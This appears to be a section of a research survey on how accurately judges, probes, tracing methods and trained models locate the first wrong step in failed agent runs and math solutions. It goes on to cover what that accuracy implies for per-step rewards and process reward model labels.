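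Suppose a judge recognizes each wrong step half the time, independently, and the first mistake leads to two more. The judge will notice at least one of the three in 87.5% of runs, but the first in only 50%. In the other 37.5%, it names a later step that is also wrong but doesn't match the label.

Some clustering would appear even if no mistake caused another, because weak agents on hard tasks make more mistakes throughout and their runs are pooled with cleaner ones. Rahman and colleagues also had language models classify each mistake as either a new fault or a consequence of an earlier one. New faults fell from 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. Two models agreed only moderately on this classification (kappa 0.64), but the trend suggests that earlier mistakes cause at least some of the clustering.

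The most noticeable mistakes are often not the first ones. Faulty actions, such as rejected commands, account for 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. Reasoning and planning errors account for 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first mistakes. A rejected command usually produces an error message, whereas a false assumption about the code may leave no visible sign for many steps.

A judge also can't expect to find something wrong at the end and work backwards. Rahman and colleagues report that the last step is labeled correct in 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs, though they also give the figure as 83.5%. The share is 70.7% in software engineering and 87.6% in terminal work.

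Part of this follows from how steps are labeled. About 43% of failed runs have no labeled mistake, so their last step automatically counts as correct. Among the other failed runs, the last step would count as correct in roughly 70%. The last step may also only submit the work, which is reasonable if the agent believes the work is finished. Such endings make the whole run harder to judge too, because the judge has to check the result itself instead of looking for an obvious failure.

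### Errors that show only later

In some tests, judges mostly name steps that are too late, even though false alarms should make them name steps that are too early. In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) tested judges on RootSE, a set of 102 failed coding runs with the earliest decisive error marked in each. The judges found 19 to 26% of errors in the first fifth of a run and 54 to 57% of errors in the middle. When they named the wrong step, it came after the labeled step in 81% of cases, by 14.5 steps on average. The judges also received the failed test and its error message, which may have drawn them toward the end of the run.

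An early error can look reasonable when the agent makes it. In the chair example, opening a price table is an ordinary action, and only the current catalogue shows that the price is out of date. If nobody opens the catalogue, the log may never contain that evidence. A coding agent may settle on the wrong cause of a bug at step 8 and then do thirty steps of sensible work based on it. A failed test at step 40 shows that something is wrong, but the judge still has to trace the failure back through those thirty steps to step 8.

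Rahman and colleagues count a step as wrong only if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, so in principle a judge can find the first mistake without any later evidence. In practice, the relevant evidence may be one line in a very long record. Wang and colleagues report that steps in coding runs average more than 5,000 characters, mostly tool output. The judge can use the later failure to work out which line mattered.

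For a decisive error or a point of no return, later evidence matters by definition. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, work this out for written mathematics. They estimate the prefix value Vₜ by letting the model continue several times from step t, and then define the best value that the solution still reaches:

V*ₜ = the largest Vₛ for any step s ≥ t.

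The failing step is the first one where V*ₜ is at most 0.1. V*ₜ can depend on later steps, so a low chance of success at step 10 doesn't count if the solution returns to a promising approach at step 15. Subhnil and colleagues prove that when V*ₜ still depends on what the model writes next, the first t steps cannot always determine it. This may limit the accuracy of step-by-step judges, but they did not measure how often it occurs, so the proof doesn't show by how much.

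Liao and colleagues provide some evidence that tracing a failure backwards helps. Their method follows information from the visible failure back to the steps where the error could have entered. It found the decisive step in 31.0% of the long Who&When logs, compared with 19.0% when a language model chose the candidate steps directly. The largest drop they report, from 32.8% to 1.7% without tracing, overstates the benefit because the version without tracing could consider only steps that began or sustained a repetitive loop.

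### Do the models' activations contain the answer?

A judge model may give the wrong step because it cannot work out the right one, or because it has the information internally but doesn't use it in its answer. Zheng, Wu and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations by testing seven small open models on Who&When.

They first ran each log through a model and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the end of every step. They then trained a linear probe on logs with known answers. The probe gives each step a score

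s(x) = w · x + b,

where x is the step's activations after standardization, and w and b come from training. The step with the highest score is the answer. A probe this simple, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) explains, is meant to read what the activations encode without learning the task itself.

Their second experiment, which they call grafting, changes the model's own answer. It uses attention heads, the components that determine how much each earlier part of the text contributes to the current computation. The procedure has four stages:

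1. On training logs with known answers, find up to five heads that most often attend to the failing step.
2. Find up to five other heads that contribute most to the step number in the model's answer.
3. On a new log, take a vote among the first group of heads.
4. Add a signal for the winning step number to the second group, and let the model answer.

The table gives exact step accuracy. The prompt column shows the best of three prompts for each model.

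| Model | Short part: prompt (%) | Short part: probe (%) | Short part: grafting (%) | Long part: prompt (%) | Long part: probe (%) | Long part: grafting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 23.8 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 10.7 | 25.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 20.6 | 44.4 | 33.3 | 17.9 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 14.3 | 47.6 | 30.2 | 7.1 | 28.6 | 10.7 |
| Llama 1B | 20.6 | 36.5 | 34.9 | 3.6 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
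| Llama 3B | 22.2 | 46.0 | 34.9 | 7.1 | 28.6 | 25.0 |
| Gemma 1B | 14.3 | 42.9 | 23.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 21.4 |
| Gemma 4B | 11.1 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 7.1 | 21.4 | 17.9 |

Both methods beat the best prompt for every model on both parts. On the short part, the probe on Qwen 7B comes close to the best prompted frontier models, which score 51 to 52%. Zheng, Wu and colleagues conclude that the models encode the right step but do not output it.

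However, the probe, unlike the prompted model, has learned from labeled examples, so it may have learned where errors usually occur in this dataset and which agents usually make them. On the short part, the probes beat Naagarajan and Streif's best fixed-position rule by 10 to 22 points, so position alone doesn't explain their results there. On the long part, they lead by 4 to 15 points, or one to four logs out of 28.

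A fairer baseline would combine a step's position with the agent's name and other simple features, and learn from the same labels. Zheng, Wu and colleagues report no such test. Xu and Gao's results suggest this baseline would be hard to beat, since their classifier based on features such as position and length found 63% of natural agentic failures in another dataset.

The probe scores could also be inflated if the researchers used the test logs to choose where to read each model's activations. Each model has dozens of possible places, and the best score among them would be partly luck. The best of 50 independent probes, each with a true accuracy of 15%, would usually find at least 8 of 28 errors, and 8 is the highest probe score on the long part. Probes on neighboring layers give similar answers, so the actual inflation would be smaller.

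In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) warns that high accuracy may reflect the probe more than the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed testing for this with random labels that a probe can learn only by memorizing them. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. Linear probes did well on this test, so memorization is less of a concern here than position and agent identity, which a linear probe could decode directly from the activations.

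Subhnil and colleagues compared probes with a simple positional rule, a comparison missing from the Who&When study. They trained the probes on the activations of Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters solving hard math problems. The rule always picked a step at the same relative position, which they fitted on other problems. On the 4B model, the probe came within two steps of the failing step in 46.3% of cases and the rule in 46.9%. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. On the 8B model, a different kind of probe scored 40.5 to 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

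Despite these results, the activations may still contain the answer. An average of five probes beat the rule by 2.6 points in one version of the test. The labels were also noisy because they were based on 4 to 16 continuations from each tested step. For about half the solutions, the researchers read the final step's activations from an earlier step. The target was also the step after which the model could rarely recover, whereas Who&When's labels come from people reading the log.

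The grafting results may also show only that the vote is fairly accurate, not that the model had worked out the answer and failed to report it. Zheng, Wu and colleagues used labels to choose the heads that vote, and a strong enough signal could make the model output any number they chose. A useful control would add a signal for the most common position instead. Always answering with that position would beat grafting for both Gemma models on the short part and for Qwen 7B on the long part.

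Small models may also fail for simpler reasons, such as losing track of the step numbers. With two of the three prompts, Qwen 7B found no errors in the long logs. A probe avoids the numbering problem because it scores the steps directly. The experiments suggest that these models' activations contain some useful information about the error, but the results are weak evidence about frontier judges, whose activations the study did not examine.

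### When the verdict is poor too

A judge can correctly decide that a run failed without identifying what went wrong. In Naagarajan and Streif's customer-service runs, counting the steps separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.716. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The number of steps can suggest that a run failed, but not which step caused the failure.

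A model's activations can also predict failure without locating the mistake. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a probe on the first step of a solution predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.787, nearly as well as a probe on the whole solution. The paper interprets this as evidence that the model's activations encode from the start whether its reasoning will succeed. A simpler explanation is that the probe is detecting hard problems. Either way, a prediction made at step 1 cannot have detected a mistake made at step 12.

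Other verdicts are inaccurate. A Mistral-24B judge called 99% of Naagarajan and Streif's runs failures, and its confidence ranked the runs no better than chance. Subhnil and colleagues found that a probe trained to predict whether a solution was correct missed most failures with a decisive step, one that had made recovery unlikely. On the 8B model, it missed 81% of these, compared with 47% of failures where another attempt from the last tested step could still have succeeded.

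Mohammadi's experiment shows how a judge can appear to catch errors it cannot detect. A scripted customer-service agent produced 100 correct runs, and a program made 300 faulty copies with one error each. Four of the six kinds of error left the agent's final reply unchanged, so a judge given only the customer's request and the reply received the same text for these faulty runs as for the originals. It still flagged 34 to 76% of them, depending on the kind of error, but it flagged the originals just as often, so its R − F was zero.

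When the same model saw every step and had to check each one, it flagged all the faulty runs of those four kinds and none of the 100 correct runs. Both the extra information and the instruction to check the steps mattered. In a later test, a judge that saw every step but had to assess only the reply scored an R − F of 0.69 on these errors, while one told to check the steps scored 1.00.

The step-checking judge also named the right step for all 209 errors it detected in actions the agent had actually taken. This shows that locating an error need not be harder than detecting it, though the runs had only about six steps, so it is weak evidence about long ones. A smaller judge, Llama-3.1-8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, which made its verdict useless, but it named the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, or 75%. Always naming the step where the agent looks up the refund policy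 would have been right about a third of the time.

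## Which methods find the step more accurately?

The fairest way to measure a method is to compare its accuracy with that of a plain prompt, using the same model, runs and information. Some methods trace a failure back through the steps that led to it, some train a model on labeled steps, and others learn from runs where the error isn't marked.

### Tracing the failure backwards

In tracing methods, a language model works out which earlier results each step used, then follows these links back from the visible failure to the step that introduced the error.

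*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts with an outline of how the agents should have solved the task. A model writes the outline from the task, the agents' roles and tools, and the wrong final answer. The input leaves out the steps in between because later steps can be consistent with an early mistake. The model then summarizes the run in short windows and picks out steps that depart from the outline.

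Next, it labels the link between each pair of suspicious steps. The six labels include "follow-up" for a step that builds on an earlier one, "correction" for a step that repairs one, and "error shift" for a step that introduces a new error. In the chair example, the model would drop the misread date at step 2 because step 4 corrects it, and would label the multiplication at step 6 a follow-up to the old price table at step 5. The model keeps up to three candidates and checks whether correcting each would have led to the right result. Finally, it compares its choice with the two steps on either side.

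FALAT identified the exact step in 38 to 46% of the short Who&When logs, depending on the model, and in 22 to 29% of the long ones. With the same models, the earlier tracing method CHIEF reached 27 to 37% on the short logs and 10 to 17% on the long ones. Rafi and colleagues did not test plain prompting with these models, so FALAT's gain over it is unknown. FALAT's layered summaries may matter more than its links. With GPT-5.4-Mini, removing the summaries lowered accuracy by 10.3 points on the short logs and 5.0 on the long ones, while removing the link labels lowered it by 4.7 and 3.4.

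DeFA, which Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defa*, released in October, has a direct comparison with plain prompts. It works in four stages:

1. It links steps that depend on each other. Some links follow from the agent software's conventions, such as a tool request and its result, and a program finds these with rules that the model writes. The model finds the rest by reading, for example when a calculation uses a number from an earlier web page.
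2. The model lists suspicious steps. If the run is long, it reads one segment in full at a time, together with summaries of the others.
3. It draws a second set of links, which show where each suspected error came from and whether later steps used, worsened or corrected it.
4. It picks the step where the agent could have acted correctly and where doing so would have turned the failure into a success.

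In one Who&When log, for example, the agents had to count the films that appear in both of two rankings. The web-browsing agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, and the assistant compared the rankings at step 16. At step 19 the system answered five, but the correct answer was six.

DeFA linked step 12 to step 16, which used the table, and step 16 to step 19, which repeated the count. The wrong answer at step 19 therefore came from an earlier error. To choose between the other two steps, the model compared the table with the assistant's reading of it. The table correctly ranked *Demon Slayer* tenth and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it, but the assistant had left out *Demon Slayer* and counted *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten. DeFA chose step 16, which matches the human label.

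These are the results on all 184 Who&When logs. For every model, the best of Zhang and colleagues' three prompts was binary search.

| Model | Best plain prompt (%) | DeFA (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 31.5 | 52.7 | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34.8 | 48.9 | 14.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 37.5 | 50.0 | 12.5 |

The links between suspicious steps contribute to this gain by helping the model choose among those steps. With GLM-5.2, the labeled step was among the final candidates in 83.2% of the logs. When Deng and colleagues kept the same candidates but hid the links, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%.

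DeFA makes 8.73 model calls per run on average, compared with one for the all-at-once prompt. ErrorProbe, the next most accurate method with GLM-5.2, makes 6.93 calls and finds the step in 43.5% of the logs.

Long runs remain difficult for DeFA, which found the step in 45.8% of logs with 11 to 32 steps (11 of 24) but only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130 (5 of 29). Its overall accuracy of 52.7% implies about 62% on logs of up to ten steps, so the overall figure mostly reflects short runs. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the model can miss links or invent them, especially when the evidence is spread across a long run.

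*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested another tracing method, which receives the correct answer, on each part of Who&When separately. With GPT-5, the method found the decisive wrong step in 47.6% of the short logs, compared with 31.7% for the best plain prompt, and in 24.1% of the long logs, compared with 13.8%.

However, another team got much better results from GPT-5 with a plain prompt in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*. Binary search with the correct answer scored 47.1% on short logs and 24.1% on long ones, almost the same as DCFA. This shows that a reported gain can depend heavily on how well a team runs the plain prompt. It does not prove that DCFA adds nothing, because that team used random halves of the dataset and may have set up GPT-5 differently.

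DCFA's last stage adds 2.7 points of accuracy, but it raises the running time from about 32 to 300 seconds per run and token use from 13,000 to 32,000.

Tracing also doesn't determine how far back to go. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions for an obscure programming language at step 8. The orchestrator passed them on at step 9, and the assistant made up an answer from them at step 12. The trouble started at step 8, but DCFA selects step 12 because its model predicts that a correction there would improve the outcome most. FALAT and DeFA also rely on such predictions, and none of the three methods reruns the agents to check them.

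### Training on labeled steps

A model can also learn from labeled examples how to locate errors. *AgenTracer* creates the labels automatically, through counterfactual replay and fault injection, then uses reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model on the resulting dataset, TracerTraj.

AgenTracer-8B found the step in 37.3% of the short Who&When logs and 20.7% of the long ones. According to figures that Rafi and colleagues take from the AgenTracer paper, Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size, found it in 5.6% and 3.5% when it read the whole log at once. AgenTracer-8B's gain over this weak baseline is large. With the same kind of prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 found the step in 38.8% and 18.9%, so training made a small model about as accurate as a much larger one from 2025. The AgenTracer paper's headline lead of up to 18.18% over such models is the largest gap it reports,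 not a typical one.

Scout, the 4-billion-parameter model from Rahman and colleagues, learns from human labels of the kind used in Traverse. The runs it trained on have a label for every step but nothing explaining the labels, so Rahman and colleagues gave the labels to Gemini 3 Flash and had it write an analysis of each run. They kept only the analyses whose verdicts matched every label. Scout first learned to imitate these analyses on 1,904 runs. It then wrote four analyses of its own for each run, and reinforcement learning favored those with the highest reward.

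The reward has to deal with the fact that most steps are correct. Let R_c be the share of correct steps that Scout marks as correct, and R_i the share of wrong steps that it marks as wrong. For a run that contains a mistake, the step score is the product

step score = R_c × R_i.

The average of R_c and R_i might seem a more natural choice. The table shows how both would score four analyses of a run with 27 correct steps and 3 wrong ones:

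| Analysis | R_c | R_i | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks every step as correct | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Marks every step as wrong | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Finds one wrong step, with nine false alarms | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Finds two wrong steps, with three false alarms | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

With the average, an inaccurate first attempt to find mistakes earns no more than marking every step as correct, so training does little to encourage the model to look for them. The product gives some reward as soon as the model finds one wrong step without marking all the others wrong too. Rahman and colleagues also rejected a reward given only when every label is right, because the model would almost never receive it on a long run.

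The full reward is

reward = 0.7 × step score + 0.3 × verdict score,

where the verdict score is 1 if Scout correctly decides whether the run contains a mistake, and 0 otherwise. If the run has no mistake, the step score is 1 only when Scout marks every step as correct. The verdict term gives Scout something to learn from when it suspects the right run but objects to the wrong step.

This reward gives no extra credit for finding the first mistake. In the example, finding the second and third wrong steps earns as much as finding the first and second, but only the latter gives the right answer on Traverse. The reward also gives some credit for random guessing, since a model that flagged half the steps at random would average about 0.25 on the step score for runs with a mistake, although it would earn almost nothing on sound runs.

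Rahman and colleagues compared Scout with the frontier judges on 258 runs that were not in Scout's training data, including 133 that contained a mistake. They report that Scout did better, but their tables give localization accuracy for the six frontier judges and not for Scout, so the size of its lead is unclear.

Scout does have reported results for a different use, picking the best of several attempts at the same task. Its choices solved 90.2% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 84.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices. On SWE-bench Verified, its lead over Gemini 3 Flash was smaller, at 78.0% to 77.4%. For this use, Scout only estimates whether a whole run is correct, so these results are not evidence that it finds the right step.

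A much simpler trained method shows how misleading high scores on injected errors can be. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents each step by its words and short letter sequences. Its program compares steps from the same run and learns to rank the labeled step above the others. It takes about 9 milliseconds per run on an ordinary processor.

RecordRoute found 90.9% of the errors in the text runs of *Who&When Pro*. It still found 86.8% when Duan and colleagues removed the task and masked the content words. This suggests that it relies heavily on the form of the text, like the classifiers that used traces left by error injection.

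RecordRoute found the decisive wrong step in only 27.1% of the 218 natural failures in TraceElephant, even though it had trained on other runs from the same benchmark. Qwen2.5-14B, an older open model with no training for the task, found it in 23.9%, only seven fewer runs.

### Learning without step labels

OAT, a 2026 method from Yeh and colleagues, is trained only on successful runs. It uses the activations of an open language model to predict what the next step should look like, given the run so far. In a failed run, it picks the step that differs most from its prediction, but an unusual step is not necessarily wrong.

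*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, from October 2026, presents SOAP, which learns from failed runs without labels on their steps. SOAP feeds these runs to an open language model and averages the model's activations over the words of each step. It then uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, to find the main directions in these averages. Most steps in a failed run are sound, so the directions should mainly reflect ordinary behavior.

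SOAP selects a group C of neighboring directions. For a step t with average activations vₜ, the score is

S(t) = 1 / (q(t) + ε),

where q(t) is the average of (vₜ · d)² over the directions d in C, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A step that fits the ordinary directions poorly has a small q(t) and therefore a high score.

To avoid blaming a more conspicuous consequence of the error, SOAP also passes some of each step's score back to earlier steps, based on how much attention the model paid to them while reading the later one:

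new score of step i = S(i) + γ × B(i).

B(i) is the attention-weighted average score of the later steps that depend on step i, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much B(i) contributes to the new score. SOAP selects the step with the highest new score.

The table shows exact step accuracy with Qwen3.5-9B and without the correct answer, averaged over three random test halves of each dataset:

| Runs | Best plain prompt (%) | OAT (%) | SOAP, scores not passed back (%) | SOAP (%) |
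|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short part | 17.5 | 16.7 | 39.2 | 47.6 |
| Who&When, long part | 16.1 | 10.1 | 33.3 | 34.5 |
| TraceElephant, CaptainAgent | 14.7 | 15.4 | 33.3 | 35.7 |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 10.9 | 18.8 | 21.0 | 23.2 |

SOAP at least doubles the accuracy of the best plain prompt on all four sets. When every method receives the correct answer, SOAP's lead on Who&When shrinks to 22 points on the short logs and 16 points on the long ones. Better prompting also removes much of SOAP's lead on the short logs. ErrorProbe, again using Qwen3.5-9B without the correct answer, reaches 39.7% on the short logs but only 21.8% on the long ones.

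Passing scores back helps mainly on the short part of Who&When. The best setting there passes each step's score back only one link, to the single earlier step that received the most attention. In the chair example, a high score at step 8 would probably go to step 6, where the wrong figure was entered, not to step 5, where the pricing agent opened the old table.

SOAP still uses step labels on a fifth of the logs, about 25 short ones and 12 long ones, to choose the directions and other settings. A simple probe trained on the same labels found 43.9% of errors in the short test logs and 20.7% in the long ones. The unlabeled runs therefore seem to add little on short logs but considerably more on long ones, though each test half has only 29 long logs.

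The evidence that SOAP learns specifically from failure is also weak. SOAP still found 33.3% of errors on the short part and 25.3% on the long part when its learned directions were replaced with random ones and the other settings were chosen again. With failed runs from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, in place of the Who&When runs, it found 42.9% on the short part, compared with 38.1% using successful MCP-Atlas runs. On the long part, it found 28.7% with either. With a mixture of successful and failed runs generated with GPT-4o, it found 46.6% on the short part, nearly as many as with the original failed runs (47.6%). Using runs from similar agents and tasks may matter more than using only failures.

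This also affects the comparison with OAT, which trained on successful MCP-Atlas runs, while SOAP learned from the benchmark being tested. SOAP still did much better than OAT when both used successful MCP-Atlas runs, but only SOAP could use labeled Who&When logs to choose its settings.

On one H200 graphics processor, SOAP takes 0.38 seconds for a short log and 0.76 for a long one, compared with about 2 seconds for an all-at-once prompt and 24 for CHIEF. It needs an open model whose activations are accessible. It handles at most 8,192 tokens at a time and drops the oldest steps if a run is longer, so it may score a late step without the earlier step that explains it.

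### Natural failures and unfamiliar systems

The failures in Who&When are natural, so the gains of DeFA, AgenTracer and SOAP there do not depend on traces left by injecting errors. DeFA gained less on injected errors. Deng and colleagues found that it beat the best plain prompt by 6 to 11 points on 300 text runs from *Who&When Pro*, compared with 12 to 21 points on Who&When. One reason is that the plain prompts were already right about 70% of the time on the Pro runs. *ReCast* measured much lower accuracy for all-at-once prompts on the same benchmark, but the two sets of scores are not comparable because Deng and colleagues used other models, selected their own sample and accepted any of several answers for some runs.

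Evidence about how well these methods work on unfamiliar agent systems is weaker. Tracing methods need no training, but the tests of FALAT and DCFA cover only the two systems in Who&When. DeFA's additional runs come from eight systems, but all of those runs contain injected errors.

Trained methods can lose most of their advantage on agent systems they weren't trained on. Duan and colleagues trained RecordRoute repeatedly on *Who&When Pro*, each time leaving out one of the dataset's eight agent systems and testing on that one. Accuracy fell from 90.9% to 49.0%, slightly below the 49.4% for always naming the last step. When they left out a set of tasks instead, accuracy was still 82.0%, so what RecordRoute learned carried over much better to new tasks than to new agent systems.

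SOAP appears to transfer better. With activations from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it found 39.7% of errors in CaptainAgent's short logs when it learned its directions from Magentic-One's runs, compared with 45.5% when it learned them from CaptainAgent's. But SOAP's other settings were chosen using step labels from half of the CaptainAgent logs. A developer with no labels for a new system could not choose settings this way, so accuracy might be lower.

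Scout was trained only on agent runs from software and terminal tasks, so BixBench tests it on both a new subject and new agent software. Rahman and colleagues report that Scout still locates mistakes there, but again they don't give its accuracy.

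## What does localization accuracy imply for per-step rewards?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the actions that earned a high reward more likely. The simplest reward depends only on the outcome. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, has the model attempt each problem several times and gives every word of an attempt the same credit. The credit is positive if the attempt did better than the group's average and negative if it did worse. The correct early steps of a failed attempt therefore get the same penalty as the mistake that ruined it. A per-step reward should penalize only the wrong step, which requires knowing which step was wrong.

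### One penalty per failed run

The faulty software runs in Traverse average 28 steps, and the best judge there named the right step in 26.8% of them. Suppose a judge with that accuracy names one step in every failed run, and that step receives a penalty. Then 73.2% of the penalties fall on other steps. If these misses are spread evenly over the 27 other steps, each gets 2.7% of the penalties, so the wrong step gets a penalty about ten times as often as any other step. For a judge with exact accuracy a on a run of n steps, the ratio is

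a(n − 1) / (1 − a),

which is above 1 whenever the judge does better than chance.

Evenly spread misses therefore add noise, but training still moves in the right direction. Because of the noise, this judge would need about 16 similar failures before the gap between the wrong step and any particular other step reached two standard errors, whereas a perfect judge would identify the wrong step from one run. Long agent runs rarely fail in the same way 16 times.

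Systematic misses do more harm. Suppose the same judge, whenever it misses, picks the step where a test fails instead of the edit that broke the code. Its exact accuracy is still 26.8%, but running the test is now penalized almost three times as often as the bad edit, so the agent learns to run fewer tests. Real misses do follow patterns. In the coding runs that Wang, Xie and Huo studied, most of the judges' wrong answers pointed to a step after the labeled one.

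The recall of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge behind the 26.8% figure, implies that it named no step in 29% of the faulty runs, so it would misplace fewer penalties than the example assumes. But it also flagged about 48% of the runs that contained no mistake. Over all 600 software runs, it would assign about 358 penalties. Of these, 82 (23%) would fall on a first mistake, 134 on other steps of faulty runs (some of which were also wrong), and 142 on runs without a mistake.

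A developer who knows which runs succeeded could cancel the penalties in those runs. Some false alarms would remain, because half of the failed software runs in the larger collection that Rahman and colleagues analyzed had no labeled mistake. A judge that must name a step in each of those runs will penalize sound steps.

### How PRM labels misplace the error

A PRM can supply per-step rewards at low cost, but it learns from its training labels where errors are. Those labels come from people, a judge or Monte Carlo estimation. Human labels are expensive, and the agreement studies showed that careful readers often pick different steps.

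Monte Carlo estimation labels steps through repeated attempts instead of having a reader judge them. A program cuts a solution off after step t and has a language model finish it several times, often eight. The soft label for step t is the share of these continuations that reach the right answer, and the hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. The first step with a hard label of 0 counts as the error. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) explicitly treats a PRM's score as the chance of success from that point, rather than as a judgment of whether the step itself is correct.

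The two can differ a lot. If v is the chance of success from a step, the chance that all eight continuations fail is (1 − v)⁸:

| Chance of success from the step (%) | Chance that the step is labeled wrong (%) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 66 |
| 10 | 43 |
| 30 | 6 |
| 50 | 0.4 |

On a hard problem, the model may succeed only 10% of the time even from a correct step, so that step has a 43% chance of being labeled wrong. If a solution begins with five such steps, all five pass only 6% of the time, so the label usually puts the error too early. On an easier problem, a strong model may notice a mistake and repair it. If it does so 30% of the time, the wrong step passes 94% of the time, and the label puts the error too late or misses it.

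Testing every step also takes a lot of compute. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a binary search that needs about 4 checks instead of 16 for a 16-step solution. But a single false label can send the search into the wrong half of the solution.

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared Monte Carlo labels with the human labels in PRM800K. The two agreed on only 61 to 67% of steps, and larger models did not produce better labels. Labels from a model with 32 billion parameters matched the human labels on 63% of steps, while those from a mathematics model with 1.5 billion matched on 66%. A process reward model trained on such labels scored the false claim that 481 is prime (it is 13 × 37) at 89 out of 100. In another solution, it scored a correct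 conversion from base 3 at 40.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on the Qwen team (2025) compared all three kinds of label in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained PRMs of the same size on each kind and tested them on ProcessBench and on best-of-8 selection, where the PRM picks one of eight solutions that a model wrote for each problem.

| Source of labels | Solutions | GSM8K F1 | Omni-MATH F1 | ProcessBench average F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
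|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Monte Carlo (their own) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The PRM trained on human labels located errors best, even though it had the fewest training solutions and they covered only MATH problems. The PRM trained on the team's own Monte Carlo labels did best on grade-school problems and badly on Olympiad-level ones, as expected from the arithmetic. It accepted 91% of sound solutions on GSM8K but only 54% on Omni-MATH. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd had the opposite problem, accepting 95% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions but finding only 4% of the errors. Monte Carlo labels therefore do not always err in the same direction.

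When a judge model overlooks an error, a process reward model (PRM) trained on its labels learns that the wrong step is correct. The judge here was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which finds the exact error in 36.6% of faulty Omni-MATH solutions. The PRM trained on its labels found 22.3% of the errors and accepted 95.4% of the correct solutions.

Because the two automatic methods fail for different reasons, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues kept only the solutions where both put the error at the same step. This left about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on it located errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. They used the same filter to build Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scores 73.5 on ProcessBench. Xie and colleagues instead cleaned the Monte Carlo labels. They used a model to discard continuations that succeeded only by correcting the step being tested, then repeatedly adjusted labels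 that conflicted strongly with the trained PRM's predictions. This raised their PRM's F1 from 30.4 to 57.4.

Formal puzzles avoid the problem because a program can work out the consequences of every action. Pisano and Navigli generated almost a million steps in 11 kinds of planning problem, such as moving blocks or solving the Tower of Hanoi, and used a planner to score each step. An optimal action earns 1, a detour 0.75, an action that the agent will have to undo 0.5, one that makes the goal unreachable 0.25, and one that the rules forbid 0. The score of 0.25 therefore marks an exact point of no return. Oddly, a forbidden move scores lower, although it leaves the puzzle unchanged. Adding this data to the usual training sets improved PRMs in mathematics and improved them even more in other domains. However, no planner can score the steps of an ordinary software task this way.

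### Step scores from outcomes alone

A PRM can also learn without step labels. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a solution is correct only if every step is correct. Its PRM gives each opening portion of a solution a probability pₜ of containing an error. Training combines these probabilities into one prediction for the whole solution and compares it with whether the final answer was right.

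The obvious way to combine them is to take the highest pₜ, but this failed. The whole solution is itself the last portion, so the PRM could predict the outcome from that portion alone, and it soon gave uninformative scores to all the earlier ones. Jia and colleagues therefore use a weighted average,

prediction = Σ wₜ pₜ, with wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α).

The number α controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Suppose a PRM gives four portions probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9. With α = 0.5, their weights are about 0.10, 0.12, 0.32 and 0.47, and the prediction is 0.68. The two most suspicious portions get most of the weight, but the PRM still learns from all four because each has some influence on the prediction.

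The method can find errors because sound openings also appear in successful solutions, which lowers their scores, while faulty openings should appear only in failed ones. Jia and colleagues prove that, with a small enough α, the correct step labels are the unique optimum. The proof assumes that sound openings are not too much rarer in successful solutions than in failed ones. This assumption would fail on a problem the model never solves, where sound and faulty openings both lead only to failure. The weakest-link assumption also conflicts with ProcessBench, where about half of the Omni-MATH solutions with a correct answer contained a wrong step. Even so, Jia and colleagues report that their PRM beats other outcome-trained PRMs at locating errors and choosing among solutions.

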